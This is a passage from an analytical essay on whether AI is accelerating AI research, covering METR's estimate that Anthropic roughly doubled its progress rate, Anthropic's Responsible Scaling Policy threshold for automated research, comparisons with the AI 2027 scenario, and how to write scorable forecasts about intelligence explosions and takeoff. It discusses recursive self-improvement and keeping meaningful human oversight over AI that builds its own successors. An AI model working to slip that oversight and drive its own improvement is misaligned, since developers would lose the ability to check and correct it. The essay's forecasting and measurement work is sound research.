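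The size of the measured speed-up depends heavily on the rate of progress in the earlier period. If Anthropic's normal rate was 12 points a year, and the 10 reflects an unusually slow period, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear earlier acceleration on several measures around the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Including the slower years before those models in the baseline therefore produces a larger speed-up.

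The measured speed-up also depends on the date chosen for the break. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If the break comes at an earlier model, Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, but if it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The rate after the break more than doubles because it then covers only two months and one very large gain. METR's later period is a year long, so a single model has less influence on it.

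Unreleased models also raise the estimate. METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR's includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, called Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models make it untenable to argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

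Including unreleased models is reasonable, since a company does its research with the models it has, whether or not it sells them. But the dates have to be comparable. Suppose one model is released in October 2025, and the next scores 20 points higher, finishes training in October 2026 and is released in January 2027. The rate is 20 points a year if we date the second model by the end of its training, but 16 if we date it by its release. Mixing the two kinds of date could by itself create the appearance of a modest speed-up.

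| Data or method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR suggests two explanations for the much lower figure in the fourth row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Either way, METR has shown an acceleration at one company much more clearly than across the whole field.

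### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but warns that this number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, so without it Anthropic would be making 1.2 units. AI would then be responsible for 40% of current progress, and research would be about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI.

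METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed a lot to total progress by growing at its usual rate. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, people who used the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. The second reason can explain a large gap. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the time. So the answers could be roughly accurate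 without contradicting METR's estimate.

People told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. In Dean Ball's terms, this is weak recursion.

The AECI also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly on work that is harder to specify, such as choosing what to research. METR thought it might be overestimating the acceleration for this reason. But it also had evidence that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world, so it could instead be underestimating the acceleration.

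### A faster rate or a runaway?

In September 2026 Naam wrote that he could see no acceleration and that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. METR's study contradicts the first claim, at least for Anthropic. Naam had only public data, while the unreleased models were an important part of what METR saw two months later. His second claim is harder to check.

We can roughly compare METR's central guesses with Naam's estimate using *r*, the size of the further gain that each gain makes possible. Suppose people and computing power provide a steady stream of improvements, and AI adds further ones. Total progress is then 1/(1 − *r*) times what it would be without AI's additions. METR's central guesses imply that AI makes progress 67% faster, which requires an *r* of 0.4. That is two to four times the 0.1 to 0.2 that Naam's estimate seemed to imply.

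The range of uncertainty includes Naam's figure. If the true speed-up is 1.3 and AI still causes 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 0.24 out of 1.3 units of progress, and *r* is about 0.18. If the speed-up is 3, *r* is about 0.53. METR's main estimate counts against Naam's figure, but the lowest estimate that METR wouldn't find surprising is almost exactly what he would have predicted.

This comparison can't show that the loop is too weak to run away, because it assumes that progress has settled at a steady rate. If *r* were above 1, progress would never settle. The calculation also can't distinguish a feedback loop from a helpful tool. If a company buys software that doubles the speed of its research, and the software never improves, the company will keep working at twice its old pace indefinitely, without an explosion.

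In the software equation from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, tripling the effective workforce makes progress about 2.2 times as fast (3^0.7) when *λ* is 0.7. METR might observe much the same speed-up whether *β*, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5 or 0.9. But if AI then did all the work on a fixed supply of chips, research would keep accelerating if *β* were 0.5 and slow down if it were 0.9.

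The measured speed-up therefore counts less against Garicano and Imas than against Naam. A doubled rate at Anthropic is compatible with their finding that AI progress has become both faster and more expensive. METR reported no evidence of strong diminishing returns or of bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next twelve months, which is some evidence against Garicano and Imas's view that ideas are getting harder to find. But METR was not confident in this conclusion. Its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

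Researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham also treat the two questions separately in a July 2026 note for METR about a new economic model of AI research. The model covers both how AI might speed up research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. We can answer much of the first question by measuring a speed-up, but only a little of the second.

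To learn about the second, we would want to know whether the speed-up itself is growing. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and the later estimates were 1.7 and 1.9. These are partly successive estimates of the same year's progress with more models included, so they don't by themselves show that the speed-up is growing. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further. That would be much more informative than the headline figure, but too little of the evidence is public to judge it.

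### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic had written down a criterion for this sort of acceleration before METR reported. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, contains a threshold for automated AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one of the two ways to meet the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem close to this.

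The other way, which people call "dramatic acceleration", is to make as much progress in one year as "one would see in two years at baseline". Anthropic notes in the policy that this isn't the same as doubling its researchers' productivity. It has several conditions, some much stricter than others.

| Condition | What is left to judgment | Evidence by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of progress in one | Which baseline to use | METR's 1.9, with 2 inside its interval |
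| Automation plausibly explains a substantial part | "Plausibly" and "substantial" | METR's guess of about 80% of the increase |
| The trend seems likely to bring still faster progress | "Likely" | METR sees a significant risk of this |
| Anthropic observes or expects the doubling | Whose forecast counts | Anthropic expects it |

The baseline is more demanding than it looks, because Anthropic compares its progress with two rates. The first is the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If that was 20% faster than the average before October 2025, METR's figure of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The second is the progress it would now expect without such help. On METR's central guesses, that is 1.2 times the old rate, so current progress is only about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If both ratios have to reach 2, the published central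 figures fall short, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figures might not.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read her colleagues' study differently. She said that, from her reading of it and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her view is reasonable if the comparison is with Anthropic's average past rate, and if an estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval is close enough to 2.

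The question had been close for months. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than 2. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version understated what was happening. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports, though, that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

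Anthropic then changed its answer within two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings had to describe risks to the business. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

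These statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. But the rule covers both observation and expectation, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without having observed a doubling. Someone who had bet on that declaration by the end of 2026 would have won, while a bet on an observed doubling would still be unsettled. It might never be settled, since Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision. It hasn't specified which future models it means or how much faster it expects them to make progress.

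Counting expectations makes sense for safety because benchmark scores improve only after the research has happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act too late. But it can be a poor way to decide who was right, since a forecaster shouldn't get credit for an outcome just because a company also expects it.

Anthropic had also recently revised the rule. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Revising the threshold before declaring it met is far better than revising it afterwards, but a bet made under the older wording would have to be scored under that wording.

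McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy. A week later, Zinner could find no announcement of the decision apart from the filing.

### Behind AI 2027, then ahead of it

Assessments of AI 2027 also seemed to reverse during the year. A grading of the scenario in February 2026 put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which two years of changes in the scenario would take about three. In November, after METR's report, Mowshowitz wrote that events were several months ahead of the scenario, and the gap on AI-driven acceleration alone was about five months.

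Both can be true because they measure different things. The February grading compared AI's overall progress with the progress predicted in the scenario. The November comparison covered only how much AI is speeding up AI research, and matched the level METR found at Anthropic to the date when the scenario reached that level. A driver can be forty miles behind schedule and still be going faster than planned, and may catch up if the higher speed lasts.

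The November comparison also needs a conversion, because AI 2027 expresses its speed-up in terms of progress on algorithms, whereas the AECI also rises with extra computing power. If computing power and algorithms would each contribute half of Anthropic's progress without AI's help, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, AI would have to make progress on algorithms about 2.3 times as fast to make total progress 1.67 times as fast. Skipping this conversion could place the same finding several months earlier or later in the scenario.

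METR's result should raise confidence in AI 2027, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up research well before it can do everything alone, and many well-informed people expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But the later parts of the scenario depend on the acceleration continuing and spreading from easily checked tasks to nearly all research, and a five-month lead on one measure doesn't show that either will happen.

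### What each camp can claim

Gradualists can say they predicted this. Christiano expected cruder AI to speed up research before powerful AI improved itself, and AI that is still worse than people at much of the work has begun to do so. The acceleration also appeared over many months and several models. But Christiano's own test was a four-year doubling of world output, and faster progress on a benchmark index doesn't meet it.

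The fast camp can read the same acceleration as the start of a runaway. The study doesn't rule that out, and Yudkowsky never claimed that AI would contribute nothing before it took over. But if Anthropic works at about double its old pace for several years, that should count against his claim that self-improvement would either fade quickly or explode.

His followers have a better argument in Anthropic's secrecy. Anthropic had several models that outsiders couldn't use, and it withheld the causes of its speed-up so that rivals wouldn't benefit. That makes it more like the company in Hanson's UberTool story than a firm that sells all its best tools. Hanson's side can answer that hiding the details makes sense only if other companies could use them, which fits Hanson's prediction that AI projects would be able to share improvements. METR studied only one company, so nobody can tell from its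 report whether Anthropic is pulling away or others have sped up just as much.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 gradualists and the fast camp both gave a 35% chance that a credible outside estimate would show a doubling by the end of the year, while sceptics gave it 15%. Such an estimate would raise the odds of each of the first two views against the sceptics' view by a factor of 2.3, but leave the odds between those two unchanged. These probabilities are invented, and the fast camp's could be higher or lower, since its members disagree about how much AI should help before takeoff. The estimate would also count less against a sceptic like Naam, who always accepted that the loop exists, than against someone who thought AI was useless for research.

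### If 2027 turns out quiet

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of the curve puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. These claims are useful to have on record because their dates will soon pass.

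If full automation doesn't happen by the end of 2027, people will probably say that the worriers were wrong again. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 40% chance of happening by then and a sceptic gave it 5%. If it didn't happen, that would favour the sceptic by a modest factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If it did, that would favour the other forecaster by a factor of 8. So without full automation by that date, the forecaster who gave 40% should lose some credibility, but not all of it.

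If no explosion came, the reason would matter too. Mowshowitz suggests that governments could stop the AI companies, the companies could stop themselves, METR's estimates could be wrong, or progress could run into bottlenecks. The last two would support the sceptics. A halt ordered by a government would be almost no evidence of how strong the feedback loop is.

Anthropic may also deliberately keep people involved. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company told investors that it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. If Anthropic keeps that oversight in place, 2027 could end without AI building its own successor, even if it could have done so. Sceptics could then say they were right, and believers could blame the precautions, unless both had agreed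 beforehand how to count a deliberate slowdown.

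## What would stricter resolution criteria have looked like?

Agreeing in advance how to count a deliberate slowdown would prevent only one of the possible arguments about a takeoff prediction. A claim about takeoff needs seven parts before it can be scored.

| Part | What it has to settle | A case where people left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the clock starts | Whether AI that writes code and generates training data is already doing AI research |
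| Measure, chosen beforehand | What people will look at | Whether to plot the strength of Go programs by year or by money spent |
| Threshold | How much is enough | How many people make a "small" team |
| Date | When the absence of the event counts as failure | Yudkowsky expected a foom "at some point" |
| Judge | Who decides | Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold for automated research |
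| Rule for unclear cases | What happens if a government halts research or a test stops working | What a quiet 2027 would show |
| A probability from each side | How much the answer is worth | Yudkowsky recalled the AlphaGo forecasts from memory, years later |

Few claims have all seven. Christiano's output test has a measure, thresholds and a probability, but no date. A conditional claim needs two dates, one for the trigger and one for the result, because without them people can postpone its resolution indefinitely.

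Choosing the judge also takes care. Manifold's market on the Olympiad bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged a success. Taken literally, this rule let Yudkowsky declare his own victory, though Christiano confirmed it in the end.

The two sides also have to state their probabilities in the same form. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave very different answers depending on whether they had to give the probability of a milestone by a certain year or the year by which it would reach a certain probability.

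### A score that rewards honesty

Forecasts given as probabilities need a scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives an event probability *q* scores log₂ *q* if it happens and log₂(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero, and worse forecasts score further below it.

A scoring rule is "proper" if people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose somebody believes the probability is *p* but says *q*. Their expected score *S*, and the rate at which it changes with *q*, are:

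*S*(*q*) = *p* log₂ *q* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*)

d*S*/d*q* = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*q*(1 − *q*) ln 2)

The rate is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so the expected score is highest when *q* equals *p*. For example, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to score about −0.88 if they say 70%, and about −1.35 if they exaggerate to 95%.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose people earned points equal to the probability they had given to whatever happened. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would then expect 0.58 points from saying 70% but 0.7 points from saying 100%.

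Many forecasters use the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* describes a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with human ones this way. The Brier score is also proper, but it hardly separates extreme probabilities. If one person gives foom a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, where lower is better. Under the logarithmic rule, the person who said 1% is ahead by 3.3 bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the difference in logarithmic scores measures how much the event favours one view over the other.

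Forecasters whose general outlook seems to be doing well can still lose points on specific predictions. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to AI trends speeding up as they did in 2026. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, he would lose about 4.6 bits for that forecast, while someone who had said 20% would lose 2.3.

### Five claims rewritten

The five questions below are new reconstructions, written in late 2026 rather than when the original claims were made. In each one, "yes" supports the claim. Each side would choose two judges, and those four would choose a fifth. If fewer than four judges agreed, or if a government or company deliberately halted the relevant research, the question would count for neither side. Yudkowsky's claims come from his debate with Hanson, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes or describes them.

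| Original claim | Rewritten question | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2011: about ten major insights, or perhaps one or two, separate AI from human level | Within five years of one program first beating the median candidate in ten exams on different subjects, will somebody match it using only 2011 methods and at most ten newer ideas? | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2011: a small team will build a "brain in a box in a basement" | Will fewer than 50 people have built the most generally capable AI system of 2023? | No |
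| Yudkowsky, 2008: an AI's improvements to itself will "stay put, not spread" | Of the five most valuable advances in AI methods from 2008 to 2023, will at least three still be in use at only one organization three years after their first use? | No |
| Gradualists, 2021: AI will make no large jump | In 2025 and 2026, will every new model raise the best score on a broad capability index by less than a year's normal progress? | Yes so far |
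| Yudkowsky, 2008: a foom will take "weeks or hours" | Within eight weeks of AI taking over all the research at an AI company, will AI beat leading experts at all desk work? | Not triggered |

**Insights.** GPT-4 probably met the trigger condition in March 2023, since it did well on a wide range of exams. That would put the deadline in March 2028. For the question to resolve yes, somebody would have to train a model while deliberately leaving out most of the ideas researchers have had since 2011, and no company has much reason to try. The judges would also need a way to count ideas. If one idea is whatever fits on a textbook page, the transformer might count as three or four.

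Hanson could say that even this stripped-down model would depend on thousands of small insights, because it would run on modern chips and software. Yudkowsky could say that passing exams isn't the same as human-level intelligence, and that he was counting the insights needed for an AI that could improve itself.

The team-size question counts everyone who worked on the system for at least a month. If the judges chose GPT-4 as the most capable system of 2023, the answer would almost certainly be no, because GPT-4 has 290 listed contributors.

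But the answer depends heavily on the year. Christiano thought probably fewer than ten people had made GPT-3, so the same question about 2020 might have resolved yes. In the 2022 argument about team sizes, Habryka said someone in 2016 could have pointed to AI projects with more than 500 employees and concluded that ten people would never catch up. Asking the question every year would have been better than asking it once.

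Yudkowsky could reply that he meant the first AI able to improve itself without help. If a team of 30 had built the leading model with other companies' chips, data and cloud services, Hanson could also have objected that the wider economy had still contributed most of what went into it.

**Shared improvements.** The judges would probably choose training neural networks on graphics chips, the transformer, and training a model on huge amounts of text before adapting it to particular tasks. Competing organizations adopted all three within three years, which leaves at most two advances that could have stayed with the organizations that developed them.

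Yudkowsky has a good objection, because his original claim was conditional. He said improvements would stay within the project that made them if AI projects at the time of takeoff still had "completely incommensurable architectures", as they did in 2008. Their architectures are now much more similar. He was also writing about changes an AI makes to itself, whereas human researchers spread improvements by publishing papers and changing jobs. And judges can choose only among advances they have heard of, which are more likely to be ones that spread. Hanson could object that the question leaves out a common way of sharing improvements, in which a company sells access to a better model without revealing how it works.

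In 2021 gradualists couldn't have named today's capability indexes in a criterion for jumps, but they could have described one to use, such as the public index that combines the most benchmarks. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40, would probably qualify. A "year's normal progress" here means the average yearly gain over the previous two years. This criterion sets a much lower bar for a jump than AI Impacts does, which requires ten years' worth of progress.

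The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that Epoch's index has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before. He describes this as a continuing trend, so it doesn't count as a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate. On Anthropic's version of the index, it gained about 11 points over Opus 4.6, or nearly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The gradualists are therefore right so far if a jump has to equal a year of progress, but wrong, at least on Anthropic's version, if six months is enough.

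The fast camp could reply that an average of 40 benchmarks will hide a jump in one decisive ability, such as hacking. Gradualists might want the question to account for spending. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may explain Mythos. A jump that came from extra spending wouldn't contradict a theory in which progress follows investment.

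People could have used history as a starting point for their probabilities. After reading some of the 2021 conversations, the forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated that about 24% of technologies had shown a discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. He pointed out that AI has nothing like the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and that after 60 years researchers may already have found the easy ideas. If the fast camp had said 24% and the gradualists 5%, two years without a jump would have favoured the gradualists by only about 0.3 bits, while a jump would have favoured the fast camp by about 2.3 bits.

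Under stricter criteria for the final stages, AI would count as having taken over a company's research if outside auditors found that all the human researchers could leave for a month without slowing progress by more than a tenth. It would count as beating experts at all desk work if it beat them in at least 95% of 200 desk jobs drawn at random from an official list of occupations. Nobody has shown that either has happened.

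Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses similar milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher" that can take over AI research and a "top-expert-dominating AI" that can automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's study of Anthropic, the group's forecasters all thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave the top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

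These figures give a rough idea of how long they expect the last stretch to take. Suppose the superhuman researcher has an 80% chance of arriving in 2027, with every day of that year equally likely, and always leads to the top-expert-dominating AI after the same delay. With a two-week delay, the chance of having both before 2028 would be about 77%. For the chance to be between 35% and 65%, the delay would have to be about two to seven months. So even people who expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 seem to expect a slower one than Yudkowsky described in 2008.

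Both sides could object to the eight-week limit. Yudkowsky could call it too strict, citing his remark about a local foom that took two years. A gradualist could say that the eight weeks start too late, because AI might already have been doing 90% of the research for years. In practice, auditors who visit every three months also can't measure a gap of eight weeks.

Rewriting the claims in 2026 improves their wording but can't supply the missing probabilities. Anyone who already knows the result can also choose a limit that gives the answer they want. The two "no" answers count against Yudkowsky's claims as reworded here, but they don't give either man a score.

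### Questions with real forecasts

Some people have asked precise questions about takeoff and collected forecasts in advance. In *After a (weak) AGI is created*, Metaculus user casens (2021) asked how many months will pass between the first "weakly general" AI and the first superintelligent one. By October 2025, 332 people had answered, and their combined estimate was 32.6 months, down from 42.2 months in November 2024.

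The forecasters were very uncertain. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that the gap would be shorter than about eight months and a 25% chance that it would be longer than ten years. It also showed a 1.2% chance of a gap of about a day or less and a 12.1% chance of one longer than 50 years.

This question has a trigger, a measure and real probabilities, but both ends of the interval are odd. The interval starts when one system passes a short list of fairly narrow tests, including a type of Turing test and a test of ambiguous pronouns. An AI might transform science before it passed the last of them, and the measured gap would then be short because the interval had started late. The interval ends only when AI can do everything that people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, or can learn to within a week. That includes cooking and professional sport, so the interval might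 continue long after AI had outdone every scientist, until a robot could match the best footballers. Users of these forecasts also disagree about how many forecasters read the definitions rather than just the title.

Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created* (2020) has the same starting point but ends at a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions. In October 2025 the median for the oracle was about 22 months, ten months less than for superintelligence. Forecasters may be allowing the extra time for robots and other practical skills. The oracle question is due to resolve in 2300 and the superintelligence question in 2200, so today's forecasters are unlikely to see either result unless the questions resolve early.

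Metaculus also has a stricter definition of general AI, but traders in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on that definition being too easy to satisfy. The market's own criterion isn't very strict either, because its creator will decide based on whether they feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets Metaculus' definition.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about faster research, in a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience forecasting AI. Their main question was whether "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and its new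 algorithms need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown fourfold.

This criterion is harder to meet than the survey's description of it as a threefold acceleration suggests. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to qualify. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The experts will score about 1.3 bits better than the superforecasters if the acceleration happens, and about 0.2 bits worse if it doesn't.

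METR and the Institute also asked which evidence would change participants' minds. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, which would remove most of the disagreement. High scores on day-long research tasks would make little difference, because many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

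The survey's weakest part is its reliance on an imaginary panel of experts to compare the models' economic value, which it needs because no single benchmark can compare a very weak model with a very strong one. The participants also seem to have understood the question differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

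The survey's main question is still open. METR later found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress, but this doesn't settle the question, because METR used a different measure and baseline, studied only one company, and found less than a threefold acceleration.

METR and the Institute also asked about four extreme events that might follow, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Energy use is much easier to check than effective compute. Matthew Barnett used it in a Metaculus question on when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of every earlier year's. But like Christiano's output test, his question could stay open long after AI had become dangerous.

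Scoring people on this sort of question is practical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports how 169 participants in a 2022 tournament did on the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well overall, so neither group can cite its overall score as a reason to trust its longer-term forecasts over the other's.

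### Objections to strict questions

A strict question can miss what people care about. METR's chart of task lengths gives precise figures, but Wiblin points out that it mostly covers well-specified programming tasks. The people METR timed were also new to the code, and someone who knew it well might have needed only a tenth of the time in some cases. So the chart can't show whether AI could run a research company. It would help to ask several narrow questions along with a broad one for the judges to decide. If the judges' answer differed from the narrow measures, people would know the measures had missed something.

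Another problem is that AI companies hold most of the evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes McCandlish as saying that outsiders find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he also expressed a fear of helping competitors. That is a reason to keep the causes of Anthropic's speed-up secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a yes-or-no answer. A company could give auditors full access and let them publish only the answer to a question that both sides had worded beforehand.

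Public evidence can help a little. In April 2026 METR looked at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and sorted the improvements by whether they came from people or AI agents. Anyone can inspect the contest, but it is far smaller than the research at a leading company. The Decoder reports that a proper measurement would need an experiment comparing the same researchers with and without AI, which METR thinks would be extremely informative but hard to organize.

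Models can also become too capable for a benchmark to measure. Wiblin says that by July 2026 the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, and the most anyone could say was that they often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours. That would have settled a question about eight-hour tasks, but a question about month-long tasks would have needed new tests. The question should therefore name a replacement test, or specify that no forecaster gets credit if the original test reaches its limit.

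The objection that nobody may be left to score the last question is harder to answer. Suppose a pessimist gives a 20% chance each year to a catastrophe that kills everyone, and an optimist gives it 1%. After any year that people survive, the pessimist scores about −0.32 and the optimist about −0.01. The optimist will win every round that anyone can score, even if the pessimist is right. They can still bet money, with the optimist paying now and the pessimist repaying a larger sum later if everyone survives, but a catastrophe would still leave nobody to score the final round. The best they can do is score events that should come earlier, such as AI taking over a company's research.

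But a theory may predict the outcome without predicting the path to it. Yudkowsky can reasonably say that his theory doesn't predict how many people will build next year's best model. He can then adopt his opponent's probability for that question, so the result won't favor either of them. Conditional questions like those in METR's survey may suit him better, because his theory should predict more about what follows once AI can do long research projects by itself.

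### Unscored reputations

Jotto999 applied this kind of standard to reputations in a 2022 essay, complaining that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts to support the track record he implied. 1a3orn came to a similar view after searching 700 pages of the 2008 debate for clear predictions, and advised readers to ignore anyone who claims a great track record without pointing to specific predictions.

This is good advice about boasting, but it doesn't show that a person without a score has poor judgment. An argument about feedback loops can be sound even if its author has never published a probability. Hanson doesn't have a score from the 2008 debate either.

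In the comments on Jotto999's essay, Christiano said he wished people had stated predictions, so that everyone could tell precisely who was right. He then offered some of his own for the next five years. He expected spending on computing power and team sizes to keep growing, and improvements from cleverness to keep shrinking. He thought AI tools would take closer to a year than a week to become twice as useful. He was willing to attach numbers to any prediction Habryka disputed, and Habryka said he would try to come up with precise questions, but their discussion seems to have ended without any.

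Christiano's five years end in May 2027. It should be fairly easy to check whether spending and teams have grown, but people will probably still disagree about whether improvements from cleverness have shrunk.
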